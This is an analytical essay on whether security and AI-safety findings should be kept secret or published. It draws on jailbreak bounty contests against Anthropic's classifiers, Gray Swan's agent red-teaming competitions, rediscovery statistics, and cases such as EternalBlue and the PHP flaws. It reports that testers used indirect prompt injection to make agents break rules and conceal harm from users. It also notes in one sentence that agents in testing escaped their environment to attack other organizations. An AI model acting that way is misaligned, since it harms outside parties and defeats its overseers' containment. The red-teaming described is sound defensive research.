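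Acting on what a monitor finds can reveal what it detects. In the First World War, British intelligence decoded a German telegram offering Mexico an alliance against the United States. It wanted the Americans to know but also wanted the Germans to keep using the code, so it made the leak appear to come from Mexico. An AI company whose monitor flags a suspicious user has a milder version of this problem. If the company closes the account at once, the user can guess which request caused the ban, but if it waits, the user may do harm.

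Swire's model ranks everything as high or low, without numbers. In *Swire on Disclosure*, Shostack (2004) liked the paper but thought Swire had underestimated how hard it is to know what attackers learn from each try. A defender who underestimates how much they learn will believe an attack is weeks away when it may be much closer. Public contests to attack AI models have since provided some of the missing numbers.

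### Anthropic's classifier challenges

Anthropic's "constitutional classifiers" check users' questions and Claude's answers. To train them, the company wrote a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content and had Claude generate artificial examples of each. Anthropic first tested a prototype privately. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the technical paper, reports that the company invited 405 of 800 applicants, based on their available time, experience and ethical judgment. About 183 took part and spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

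Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a "universal" jailbreak, meaning a single approach that drew detailed answers to all ten questions. Nobody found one, but the prototype was too strict to sell because it also refused many harmless requests.

The company then built a more practical version. In an automated test with 10,000 artificial attacks, 86% succeeded against Claude alone and 4.4% against Claude with the classifiers running. The classifiers raised computing costs by 23.7%. On February 3, 2025, Anthropic published the design and invited the public to attack the new version for a week. Participants knew the method but not the classifiers' weights, which is roughly the situation Kerckhoffs told designers to expect.

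According to Anthropic's post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 people took part in the company's challenge, holding more than 300,000 chats and spending about 3,700 hours on eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got past the safeguards on all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh. Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak and another had come close, and it paid the four a total of $55,000.

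Invited testers had faced a stricter system, so this result doesn't prove that the public is better at finding flaws. The contest was also easier than a real attack. An automatic grader told participants immediately whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real poisoner would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, but in normal use it could update them and investigate people who kept triggering them.

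The contest may have made the safeguard look better than it was. The programmer Simon Willison was disappointed that the prototype's testers had to find one universal jailbreak. An attack that worked on only some of the questions would also have revealed a worrying gap, because a criminal may have only one question.

Anthropic's next paper, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), partly answered this complaint. It counted any attack that drew sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight questions. Testers had found 13 such attacks in 695,000 queries on the older type of system. They found 2 in 226,000 queries on a new type, which judges Claude's answer together with the user's request. At the old rate they would have found about 4, so the difference could easily be chance. On a version of the new type that uses less computing power, they found 5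 in 569,000 queries, compared with about 11 at the old rate. That is better evidence of progress, although Anthropic had changed the questions and the payments to testers in between.

More than 1,700 hours of attacks on the final version produced no universal jailbreak, and the classifiers flagged only 0.05% of ordinary traffic. But Cunningham and colleagues add in a footnote that experts outside the bounty program, using automated tools and a lot of effort, did find universal jailbreaks for the cheaper version, where bounty hunters had found none. An unclaimed bounty is therefore weak evidence that a well-equipped attacker would fail. This result also suggests that a company should give some experts private access as well as running public contests.

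### The Gray Swan competitions

Larger contests have tested many companies' models at once. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one that the security company Gray Swan ran in March and April 2025, with sponsorship from the UK AI Security Institute and several AI companies. The targets were agents, AI systems that act through tools such as email or shopping software. Almost 2,000 people attacked 22 models in 44 simulated jobs for $171,800 in prizes. Each job had rules, such as a ban on revealing another patient's medical records, and participants tried to make the agent break them. Automated judges scored the entries, and experts from the British and American government institutes handled appeals.

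Participants made about 1.8 million attempts, and more than 62,000 of them (about 3.4%) succeeded. They made every model break its rules in every type of task. The success rate was much higher per session than per attempt, since a person may try many times in a session. Direct attacks succeeded in 5.7% of sessions, compared with 27.1% for indirect attacks, in which the attacker plants instructions in material the agent will read. A company that tests only what its own customers type would miss the indirect attacks, and so most of this danger.

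The organizers then tried 4,700 of the best attacks on 19 models, including some that had not been in the contest. Most models broke the rules in nearly all the jobs within 10 to 100 tries. This is the sort of figure Shostack wanted. If a hidden safeguard fails within 100 tries, its secrecy may protect it for only an afternoon. Skilled people had already perfected these attacks, though, and a beginner starting from nothing would take longer.

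A successor in late 2025 tested only indirect attacks and made the task harder by requiring participants to get an agent to do something harmful while keeping its final message from showing the user that anything was wrong. Dziemian and colleagues report that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even at 0.5%, an attacker would succeed about once in 200 tries, and a program can easily make that many.

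These rates probably overstate the danger of a single real attack, because participants saw the conversation in advance and knew which action they had to cause. Participants also showed little sign of running out of flaws to find. Successes on each model kept accumulating at a steady rate, but would have slowed if the model had only a few weaknesses.

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, helped analyze the data. Its *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* stresses that models differed sharply and that the more capable ones weren't consistently safer. A hospital choosing an agent could use that comparison without seeing any of the attacks. CAISI also argues that security tests have to keep changing, because developers learn to resist the attacks in a fixed test while real attackers invent new ones.

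Gray Swan has therefore kept running the contest. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, lists further rounds through August 2026. Reflection is also helping to sponsor a three-week public bounty on agents in the form companies deploy. In October 2026, Gray Swan relaunched its contest site with $300,000 in prizes, as Kahn (2026) reported in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*.

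Some companies run their own bounty programs. IBM has offered up to $100,000 in total for jailbreaks of its Granite models with their safeguards switched on. But many bug bounties pay for conventional security flaws and not for failures of a model's safeguards. OpenAI raised its top reward, which is for exceptional security flaws, to nearly $172,000 in November, according to Ticong (2026) in *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties*. In 2024 Klyman and colleagues criticized the same gap in a bounty program for AI models that Congress had ordered the Defense Department to set up, and drafted legislation to extend it to cover unsafe behavior.

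### Publishing the test but not the attacks

No company has tested the same safeguard both with its design hidden and with its design public, so the contests can't directly settle which approach makes it stronger. They do show that a company can invite attacks on a safeguard without publishing every attack that succeeds.

Dziemian and colleagues released their test software so that other researchers could try their own attacks on any model, but they withheld nearly all the successful attacks. They published 95 attacks on the open model Qwen after checking that none of them worked on any of the closed models. Each participating company received the attacks on its own models and on open ones, while CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute received the full set. Other researchers can ask to have a model tested against a larger private collection.

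This arrangement protects users while companies fix the flaws, and it keeps developers from training a model merely to pass the test. But a company doesn't receive the attacks on its competitors' closed models. CAISI found that attacks on more robust models were especially likely to work on weaker ones, so the developers of weaker models could learn a lot from those attacks if CAISI, the British institute or the competitors shared them.

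Microsoft made a different choice with its own public contest. *LLMail-Inject* (2025) describes the contest and provides a public dataset of the attacks, which any student or small company can use to train a defense without asking permission. Attackers can use it too, but they gain less as developers train against the examples. Publishing a whole collection makes the most sense once the developers of the most important target systems have had time to train against it.

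### Which operating details to keep secret

People who support publishing a safeguard's design often still want to hide the details of how a company runs it. The best argument for hiding them concerns failures that nobody has fixed. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compares attacks on software flaws after full and limited disclosure. Full disclosure made attacks spread faster, reach more targets and become more likely to start soon after the report. Swire had recommended waiting for a patch before disclosing a flaw for a similar reason. The experts he interviewed told him that knowledge of an attack often spreads surprisingly slowly, partly because many attackers only follow a script and don't know what to do if a step fails. AI models that can repair a faulty script make this protection less reliable than it was in 2001.

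How long to wait before publishing a flaw in an AI safeguard depends on who has to act. A company may need only days to fix its own hosted chatbot. If the attack also works on competitors' models, those competitors should hear about it privately before the public does, as in coordinated disclosure. Attackers can test their own copies of an open-weight model, so a long delay mainly leaves the businesses that use the model unaware of the danger.

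Thresholds and monitoring rules deserve secrecy for a different reason. They are easy to change, which makes them the part of a safeguard most like a key. Swire thought that a defender who keeps changing hidden defenses can make every attack resemble a first attack. *Gaming Security by Obscurity* explores the related possibility that a system can benefit from attackers' ignorance by studying them and adapting. Cryptographers usually assume that attackers will eventually find any workable method, but real attackers have limited skill. A company can benefit in this way if it changes its monitoring rules every few weeks, but the benefit will probably shrink each month if it hides the rules and never updates them.

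A company can keep the exact threshold secret and still tell the public how strict it is. Cunningham and colleagues did this when they reported setting some classifiers to refuse 0.1% of the chats in a public collection. Customers can use that number to judge the inconvenience, and other researchers can use it to compare designs fairly, but an attacker can't use it to tell whether a particular request will get through. A company can similarly disclose that it monitors for misuse, what kinds it looks for and how often it raises false alarms, without listing the signals that trigger an investigation.

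A safeguard's design is worth publishing because other developers can copy it, outsiders can point out mistakes, and attackers who can query the system will learn much of how it behaves anyway. Test results are worth publishing too, including the number of failures, the hours testers spent and the conditions that made the test easy or hard. Without them, a buyer can't tell a strong safeguard from one that nobody has seriously attacked. A company might hide a high failure rate for fear of losing business, but that has little to do with security.

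Swire expected this sort of excuse. He argued that companies with market power tend to hide more about their systems than is good for society, and that government agencies have strong incentives to do the same because they don't face competition. He also concluded that security clearances and classification, which suit many military secrets, generally don't suit civilian computer security. They are a particularly poor fit for AI safeguards because the secrets most worth keeping are thresholds that may change next week and flaws that should be fixed as soon as possible, and most of the engineers who need to know them work for private companies.

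## Whether secrecy keeps findings from rivals

A government can keep a finding from its own country's software maintainers by classifying it, but keeping it from a rival is harder because the rival may steal it or discover it independently.

### What Soviet spies took from the Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, is the usual model for a secret AI program. Soviet intelligence had several sources inside its Los Alamos laboratory, including three men who had official permission to work there. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who came with the British team, handed over a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in June 1945, a month before its first test. Theodore Hall, another physicist, was 19 when he began passing on information. David Greenglass, a machinist, supplied sketches of parts for the explosive lenses.

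The first Soviet atomic bomb, tested in August 1949, closely copied the American design. In 1951 Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy estimated that spying had saved the Soviet Union at least 18 months. The historian David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), thought Soviet scientists could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without spying. On these estimates, spying may have shortened the American lead from about six years to about four.

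The theft didn't save more time because the Soviets still had to find uranium, build a reactor and extract plutonium from its fuel. The nearest equivalent constraint in AI is computing power, since a rival that steals a training method still needs chips to use it. However, a rival that steals the details of an unpatched software flaw can attack the same day.

American officials also didn't know they had lost the secret. Weeks before the Soviet test, the CIA thought the Soviets would most likely have a bomb in mid-1953. A government that relies on a secret lead to give it time for safety work could also overestimate how much time it has.

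### How secure the AI laboratories are

In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the research organization RAND defined five levels of security for AI companies, based on the attackers a company can withstand. The first level covers amateurs, and the second covers professional hackers who go after easy targets. The third covers criminal syndicates and disloyal insiders. The fourth covers routine operations by the most capable states, and the fifth covers those states' top-priority operations. RAND thought protection against the most capable attackers would take much more investment over several years.

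Anthropic, a leading AI company, introduced measures under its security standard in May 2025 that were meant to stop criminal groups and most other non-state attackers. They did not cover sophisticated insiders or states that specifically target the company, so the protection was at about RAND's third security level, or slightly below it.

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing used an unknown software flaw to leave their test environment and attack other organizations, according to *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI's ability to find and fix such flaws. This differs from a spy breaking in, but it suggests that a leading company can overestimate its own barriers.

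Findings are also harder to guard than weights. Limiting how fast data leaves a network makes weights harder to steal, but an employee can remember a safety result and tell someone outside the laboratory. A laboratory could therefore reach RAND's fourth security level for its weights and still fail to keep most of its findings secret.

Moving the work to government networks wouldn't necessarily protect the findings, because a Mythos model reportedly got into almost all of the government's classified systems quickly. It seems safest to assume that a determined major power will eventually get any finding that many people at a laboratory know. Criminals and terrorists have fewer ways to recruit a researcher, so secrecy can keep findings from them for much longer.

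### Rediscovery rates before AI

Security researchers have measured how often different people find the same software flaw, but the two best-known studies appeared in 2017, before AI systems were finding many flaws.

In the RAND report *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) studied a collection of exploits, programs that take advantage of a flaw. One private research group developed the 207 exploits between 2002 and 2016, according to Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate*. Ablon and Bogart estimated that outsiders find and disclose about 5.7% of the flaws in such a stockpile within a year. If that rate stayed constant, outsiders would find about 44% of the flaws during the ten years for which American officials classify information by default.

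Ablon and Bogart also estimated that exploits stay secret for 6.9 years on average, but that about a quarter become public within 18 months. At 5.7% a year, a quarter would take almost five years to become public, so the yearly figure may be too low for newly found flaws.

A Harvard team found a higher rate. *Measuring Vulnerability Rediscovery* (Schneier, 2017), whose abstract was posted that July, reported that 15% to 20% of flaws were found independently by at least two people within a year. That estimate was too high, partly because some of the duplicates in the Chrome browser's records came from Google's automatic testing software finding the same flaw again, or from one person reporting it repeatedly. In October, *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) corrected the overall rate to 12.7%, or 340 of 2,679 serious flaws. The rate was 10.8% for Chrome, 14.0% for the Firefox browser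 and 21.9% for Android phones. It was 3.5% for the encryption library OpenSSL, but that figure is based on only 57 flaws, two of which were rediscovered.

The gap between the studies is even wider over the usual 90-day disclosure period. Ablon and Bogart found less than 1% rediscovery in that time, while Herr and colleagues found 9.5% for Chrome and 20.2% for Android. Most of the difference probably comes from what each team counted:

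- Ablon and Bogart started with flaws that a skilled group had chosen for use in attacks and checked whether they later became public. Only about 127 of the exploits had the dates needed for this.
- Herr and colleagues counted cases in which two parties reported the same flaw to the developer. They used popular programs that many people examine, often for a reward.

The RAND figure is therefore a better guide to an intelligence agency's stockpile, and the Harvard figure is a better guide to flaws found with common tools. Both are probably too low, because a spy who finds a flaw has no reason to report it. Developers' records also miss some duplicate discoveries. Two groups found the Heartbleed flaw in OpenSSL within days of each other in 2014, but OpenSSL's records credited only one.

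### Rediscovery with AI

Many people can now ask similar models to search the same code. In May 2026 Douglas Bagnall, who works on the file-sharing software Samba, estimated that "maybe a third" of its valid security bugs were being reported more than once (Bagnall 2026, in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*). Linus Torvalds, who created the Linux kernel, complained of "enormous duplication" from people using the same tools, according to Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports*. Linux maintainers now ask people to treat any bug found with a language model as already public.

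Lbath and colleagues describe a PHP flaw that three parties reported within six weeks in autumn 2026. Attackers tried to exploit it before the agreed period of secrecy ended.

Bagnall's estimate is an impression from one project, and it isn't a yearly rate like those from 2017. An experiment by the security company AISLE gives firmer numbers. In *HoF-Bench*, Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues (2026) asked ten cheaper models to find 95 flaws that AISLE's AI system had already found. The models saw the vulnerable code but not the descriptions or fixes. After four attempts, the best model had found 65 of the flaws, and all the models together had found 85. Three inexpensive models, with twelve attempts split among them, found 70 for $66.

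The test was easier than a real search because AISLE told the models which files to examine. A rival would have to search the whole program and sort through many other reports. But the result shows that hiding the details of a flaw may not help much if a company announces which part of a program contains it.

When the models first wrote themselves a summary of the program, 21 flaws were found by every model and 11 by none. Eighteen of the 21 were in JavaScript or PHP, languages common on websites, while nine of the 11 were in C, the language of most operating systems. Secrets about operating systems may therefore last longer than secrets about web applications.

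Even the same model often finds different problems in the same code from one run to the next. Tal, Kloos and colleagues (2026), in *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0*, ran models five times on identical code and compared their reports with those of a conventional scanner from the security company Snyk. The models reported 161 problems that the scanner hadn't, and 80 of these appeared in only one of the five runs. Some may have been false alarms. When Claude confirmed one of the scanner's findings, it usually did so in all five runs. A flaw that turns up in one run out of five may stay secret for a while, but a rival can improve the odds of finding it by repeating the search many times.

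People are also finding long-hidden flaws faster. Lbath and colleagues found that, where the age of the code was known, people reported serious flaws at least ten years old 6 to 11 times as often in mid-to-late 2026 as in 2025. Few of these reports name the tool that found the flaw, so AI's share is uncertain. Still, an agency that expects a flaw to stay hidden for RAND's 6.9 years is probably relying on an outdated number.

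Findings other than software flaws are also rediscovered. Outsiders later found cryptographic methods that British and American agencies had kept secret, and two AI laboratories made separate discoveries in cryptography in 2026.

### How far behind the Chinese models are

If a finding depends on having a very capable model, secrecy can last roughly until rivals have one too. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, compared two open-weight Chinese models with closed American ones. On short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched models released four months earlier. On longer simulated attacks, it matched one released almost seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the institute had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months.

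The institute cautioned that this didn't show whether open models would match Mythos Preview's recent jump in ability. In August the Chinese company Z.ai announced an open model, GLM-5.3, that came close. It was so good at finding and exploiting flaws that Z.ai delayed releasing its weights by two weeks to strengthen its safeguards (Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026)). In a comparison by Anthropic that Lbath and colleagues cite, GLM-5.3 produced complete attacks on browser software in 12% of attempts, against 14% for Mythos Preview, which had reached Anthropic's partners four months earlier.

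Other measurements give a longer gap. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports the American testing center's estimate for DeepSeek's model across a range of abilities. Lbath and colleagues also found a gap of about eight months on twelve security benchmarks. In documented use on real software, they found that open models were about ten months behind in finding flaws unaided and about 14 months behind in finding them with an expert's accuracy. These last two delays are upper limits, because a model may have an ability long before anyone publishes an example of it.

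*China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, puts the performance gap at about 3%. That figure can't be converted into a lead in months, since the last few points on a test may be much harder to gain than the first. Barnett and Scher list how to measure an American lead among the unsolved research problems. Unreleased models make the lead harder to measure, because either country may have systems that outsiders haven't tested.

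Chinese companies may be closing the gap partly through distillation, or training one model on another's answers. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from the Washington policy group SCSP, treats the practice as a threat to the American lead.

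Classifying safety research would do little to prevent distillation, because the rival trains its model on the outputs of a product on sale and doesn't need the research behind it. Blocking fraudulent accounts would do more. Distillation doesn't directly reveal an unpublished finding, but it can help a rival build a model it could use to make the same finding.

Chip controls may widen the gap again. A US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, requires licenses for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (November 2026). Chinese laboratories had been using Nvidia chips in such data centers abroad without importing them. If it loses that access entirely, the Chinese company Moonshot expects to wait a year or more between major releases,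 twice as long as now, according to unnamed sources cited in The Business Times article *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (November 2026).

Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that the combined pressures could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind. This is a forecast, since the rule is only weeks old. If it proves right, the added delay will come from restricting chips and access to American models, without classifying safety findings.

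### How much time secrecy can buy

Some findings are easy to reproduce because a rival needs only public code and a good AI model. Others depend on data or skills that few people have, such as measurements from nuclear tests or an expert's judgment about which steps in making a weapon are hardest. Better AI makes some of those skills easier to acquire, but it can't recreate unpublished experimental results.

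These rough estimates assume that nobody steals or leaks the finding:

| Finding | What a rival needs to reproduce it | Likely delay from secrecy |
|---|---|---|
| A flaw in widely used public software | The code and a capable model | Weeks to months, or none if others have already found it; longer for difficult flaws in C |
| A dangerous ability of an unreleased model | A model of similar ability | About 4 to 14 months |
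| A general alignment or interpretability method | Skilled researchers and a model to study | Months, or none if the basic method is already public |
| A result that depends on restricted data or rare expertise | The data or the experts | Possibly years |

Keeping a software flaw from rivals for weeks is useful only if the software's maintainers know about the flaw and use that time to write a patch. Long secrecy is much easier to justify for restricted weapons data, which most software maintainers and hospital security staff don't need.

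## Whether attackers or defenders gain more from a published finding

Keeping a finding secret for a few months can be very valuable or useless, depending on what attackers and defenders would have done with it in that time. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) proposes a way to compare how much a published finding helps each side. It mainly considers deliberate misuse and leaves out the other benefits of open science, such as economic growth and public oversight of laboratories. A finding that helps attackers more than defenders could therefore still be worth publishing.

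### Shevlane and Dafoe's framework

Attackers gain little from a publication if they would have discovered the same thing themselves or heard it from other attackers, or if they can't understand it or lack the equipment and skills to use it. Publication helps attackers most in what Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone", where they are skilled enough to apply a finding but not to make it. Beginners can fall in this zone if the publication includes ready-to-run attack code, and so can experts if the finding is an insight that only a handful of scientists could have had.

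Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers deciding whether to publish a risky paper should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. They reject the common defense that somebody else would soon publish the same result, because every researcher in the field could say the same.

Defenders gain little if they already knew about the danger. Otherwise, their gain depends on how many people will work on a fix, whether a good one exists, and how quickly it spreads. Software defenders tend to gain more because programmers can often write a patch in weeks and send it out over the internet. Locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher showed how someone with one ordinary key to a building could work out the master key, and the only complete remedy was to stop using master keys, one building at a time. Defenders gain even less from published nuclear engineering, since a blueprint for a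 uranium centrifuge doesn't help them build better bunkers.

In 2019 OpenAI released its text-writing model GPT-2 in stages and called this an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from software security. Two master's students who published their own copy of the model objected that software researchers often wait only about a month before disclosing a flaw. Shevlane and Dafoe thought the comparison with software was misleading, because people who misuse AI often exploit social habits instead of faulty code. For example, criminals had already faked a chief executive's voice on the telephone, and no patch can fix the useful habit of recognizing people by their voices.

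Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws would. But they wrote when the main worries about AI misuse included fake text and voices. Models now find flaws in ordinary software, which programmers can patch. The lessons from publishing software flaws apply to these findings, to the extent that they still hold for software itself.

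### A worked comparison

Suppose a software flaw would cause 100 units of loss a year if attackers had it and nobody was protected. A government keeps it secret but tells 5% of the defenders, who protect themselves. Let q be the probability that attackers get the flaw during the year, whether through discovery, theft or a leak. The expected loss is 95q.

Suppose the government instead tells the developer, and 80% of defenders install a patch before the details come out. Every attacker then learns of the flaw, but only 20% of the systems are still exposed, so the loss is 20. Publication is better if the loss under secrecy, 95q, is more than 20, which happens when q is above about 21%. If 95% of defenders patch in time, the threshold falls to about 5%. If there is no fix, even the defenders who know the secret can't protect themselves. The loss is then 100q under secrecy and 100 under publication,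 so secrecy is better unless attackers are certain to get the flaw anyway.

These numbers are only illustrative and rest on some strong assumptions. One is that all attackers can use whatever is published. If the attackers able to use it would do only half the damage, the damage from publication is 10 and the threshold drops to about 11%. Another is that whoever obtains the secret does as much damage as all attackers together would. A foreign spy agency might use the flaw quietly against a few targets. If it did only a quarter of the damage, the threshold would rise to about 84%. A government that mainly fears quiet spying by one rival therefore has a better case for secrecy than one that fears criminals.

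The time horizon matters at least as much, because the chance that someone rediscovers a secret flaw grows every year, while defenders keep installing patches after publication. The table uses the yearly rediscovery rates of 5.7% and 12.7% from the 2017 studies by RAND and the Harvard team. It assumes that attackers who get the flaw keep using it undetected, and that the unpatched share is 20% in the first year and halves each year after that.

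| Years | Total loss under secrecy, q = 5.7% a year | Total loss under secrecy, q = 12.7% a year | Total loss after publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 12 | 20 |
| 2 | 16 | 35 | 30 |
| 4 | 51 | 106 | 38 |
| 10 | 252 | 465 | 40 |

Secrecy does better if someone notices the first attacks and everyone is protected by the end of that year. At the lower rate, its expected loss over ten years is then about 42, almost the same as for publication. So even on this generous assumption, classifying a fixable flaw for the default ten years is no better than publishing it.

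### EternalBlue and WannaCry

The NSA discovered a flaw in Microsoft Windows' file-sharing software and built an attack tool for it called EternalBlue. It reportedly used the tool for more than five years without telling Microsoft. Then a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers got hold of some of the agency's tools. Microsoft released a patch on March 14, 2017, reportedly after a warning from the NSA, and the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue a month later.

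On May 12 a program called WannaCry used EternalBlue to spread between computers, locking files and demanding payment. It reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. In England it disrupted at least 80 of the 236 trusts that ran public hospitals and other health services. The American and British governments blamed North Korea.

The agency lost this secret through a leak or theft, and the secret included a finished tool that less skilled attackers could use. RAND's rediscovery rate doesn't measure leaks or theft. An official who had looked only at that rate would have seen about a 25% chance of someone else finding the flaw within five years and thought the secret fairly safe.

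WannaCry is weaker evidence about what earlier disclosure would have achieved. Its victims hadn't installed a patch that had been available for almost two months, although users of the outdated Windows XP had no free patch until after the attack. Still, if the NSA had told Microsoft about the flaw five years earlier, many hospitals would at least have replaced their vulnerable machines by 2017.

### The Vulnerabilities Equities Process

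The US government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to tell a company about a flaw or keep it secret for spying and other operations. The Obama administration set up the process, and the Trump administration published its unclassified charter in November 2017. The Washington Times (2017) linked the release to growing concern about hoarded flaws and about lost hacking tools that attackers had since used.

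The White House charter, *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government*, makes the public's interest in cybersecurity its primary focus. A board considers each flaw, with officials from the intelligence agencies and departments such as Commerce and Homeland Security. According to CIO Dive, a trade publication, the board weighs four interests: defense; commerce; international partnerships; and intelligence, law enforcement and operations. If the board votes to disclose, the affected company should be told within seven business days "when possible", according to EPIC's *White House Vulnerability Review Charter Provides Process for Disclosing Tech Flaws* (2017).

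The board also has to consider the value of using the flaw against others, which the worked comparison omits. If that value is 15 units a year, the threshold for disclosure rises from 21% to about 37%. An intelligence agency can describe this benefit in detail from its own operations. Secrecy harms hospitals and businesses that have no seat on the board and don't know the flaw exists. The White House answers that departments with protective missions take part, but those departments have to argue for victims nobody can yet identify.

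The NSA, which uses such flaws, also runs the board's secretariat and writes its annual public report. Outsiders can't check individual decisions, and agreements with companies or foreign governments can restrict what the board may disclose. The charter is executive policy, so a president can change it without Congress.

For AI safety research, the largest gap is that the charter covers only flaws in information systems and technologies. It would apply to a flaw that a model found in Windows, and perhaps to a weakness in an AI company's own software, but not to a finding that a model can help make a pathogen or deceive its testers. An equivalent board for those findings would need public health officials and AI developers, who know how they could use a warning. It would also have to work quickly, because a board that debates flaws one at a time could easily fall behind a model that finds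 thousands.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

The secrecy in the PHP case was much shorter, and the people involved always meant to end it with a patch. About 70% of websites use PHP. In 2024 a developer noticed the first signs that a server running out of memory at the wrong moment could corrupt its own data. Nobody could show how to exploit the flaw, and the security team, which decided by consensus, couldn't agree on a fix. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) calls the delay "a structural failure".

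On August 11, 2026, the security company Calif reported that an attacker could use the problem to run code on a server without logging in. OpenAI independently reported the same cause that day, and Wiz reported further ways to exploit it on August 24. With three reports in two weeks, q was plainly high, and years of secrecy would have been reckless. Immediate publication would also have been unwise because there was no fix. *PHP2Shell* (Pearlman, 2026) reports that the eventual fix changed about 200 files.

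The group kept the secret for ten weeks, until the day before the patches came out. On October 20, a forum user revealed the flaws' identifying numbers and the range of affected versions (Poireault, 2026, *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch*). Pearlman adds that Calif then mistakenly published a video of its attack working. The software supplier Chainguard released the fix about six hours early, saying it had seen attempts to exploit the flaws. Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, argues that the reports Chainguard relied on don't hold up. But Amazon recorded an attempt four days before the patches, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026).

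The leak helped defenders too. The European Union's emergency response team and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organizations to prepare to patch. The European team also suggested that organizations unable to patch at once disconnect exposed applications. Greig (2026) reports in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* that companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline. They could do this knowing only that a serious flaw existed and which software had it.

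Attackers became much more active once the patches were out (Arghire, 2026, *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*). By October 29 the security company GreyNoise had seen at least six successful attacks. Another company, Dream, reported 24 compromised firewalls, most of them attacked on October 23 and 24. The attacker, whom Dream believes to be Chinese, started with about 19,000 firewalls and narrowed them to 240 targets (Greig, 2026, *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge*). The attacker apparently wrote the attack program, which needed a second flaw, in Linux, to take full control. Skilled spies may have broken in elsewhere without anyone noticing, but most of the known damage followed the patch rather than the leak.

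With open-source software, releasing a patch in effect publishes the vulnerability, and almost nobody is protected at that moment. This is a problem for the worked comparison, which assumed that most defenders patch before publication. In *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure*, Barnes (2026) and a member of the PHP Foundation's security team discuss why fixes reach servers more slowly than browser updates reach users. According to InfoQ, operators were still working out on the day of the release whether they ran PHP and where to get the new version.

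The loss then depends on how quickly people install the patch. If the exposed share starts at 100% and halves every month, it averages about 12% over the first year, and publication is better if q exceeds about 13%. If the share halves only every three months, it averages about 34% and the threshold rises to about 36%. Governments could therefore make disclosure much safer by helping hospitals and small businesses patch faster.

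A patch may also fail to fix the flaw. In November PHP's developers fixed seven more critical flaws, one of which came from an incomplete repair in October (Arghire 2026, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*). Attackers who had studied the first patch had a good idea of where to look.

### The H5N1 papers of 2011 and 2012

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, made versions of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets. Scientists use ferrets to study flu because ferrets catch it much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections, but it rarely passed from one person to another.

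That December the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended that the journals *Science* and *Nature* publish the general results without the methods and mutations, and that laboratories with a good reason to see the details receive them privately. This graded disclosure failed largely because nobody had a system for choosing the recipients. Experts at a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 concluded that setting one up would take too long, and favored full publication after a delay.

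In March the board reviewed revised papers and changed its advice. It backed Kawaoka's paper unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June, after Fouchier had obtained an export license from the Dutch government.

The comparison supports the board's original advice. Health services had limited stocks of H5N1 vaccine, and manufacturers would have needed months to make enough for a new strain. Supporters of publication replied that laboratories could look for the dangerous mutations in samples from birds and start preparing earlier. That was a real benefit, but it depended on the same details that would help someone make the virus, so removing them would have removed much of what surveillance laboratories wanted.

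The two teams' similar results also show why q has to describe attackers and not scientists in general. Expert virologists could make this discovery independently, but a terrorist group probably couldn't. Nobody has publicly linked an attack to the papers, but that doesn't show the board was right to change its mind, because the feared disaster, though enormous, was always unlikely.

### The balance in four domains

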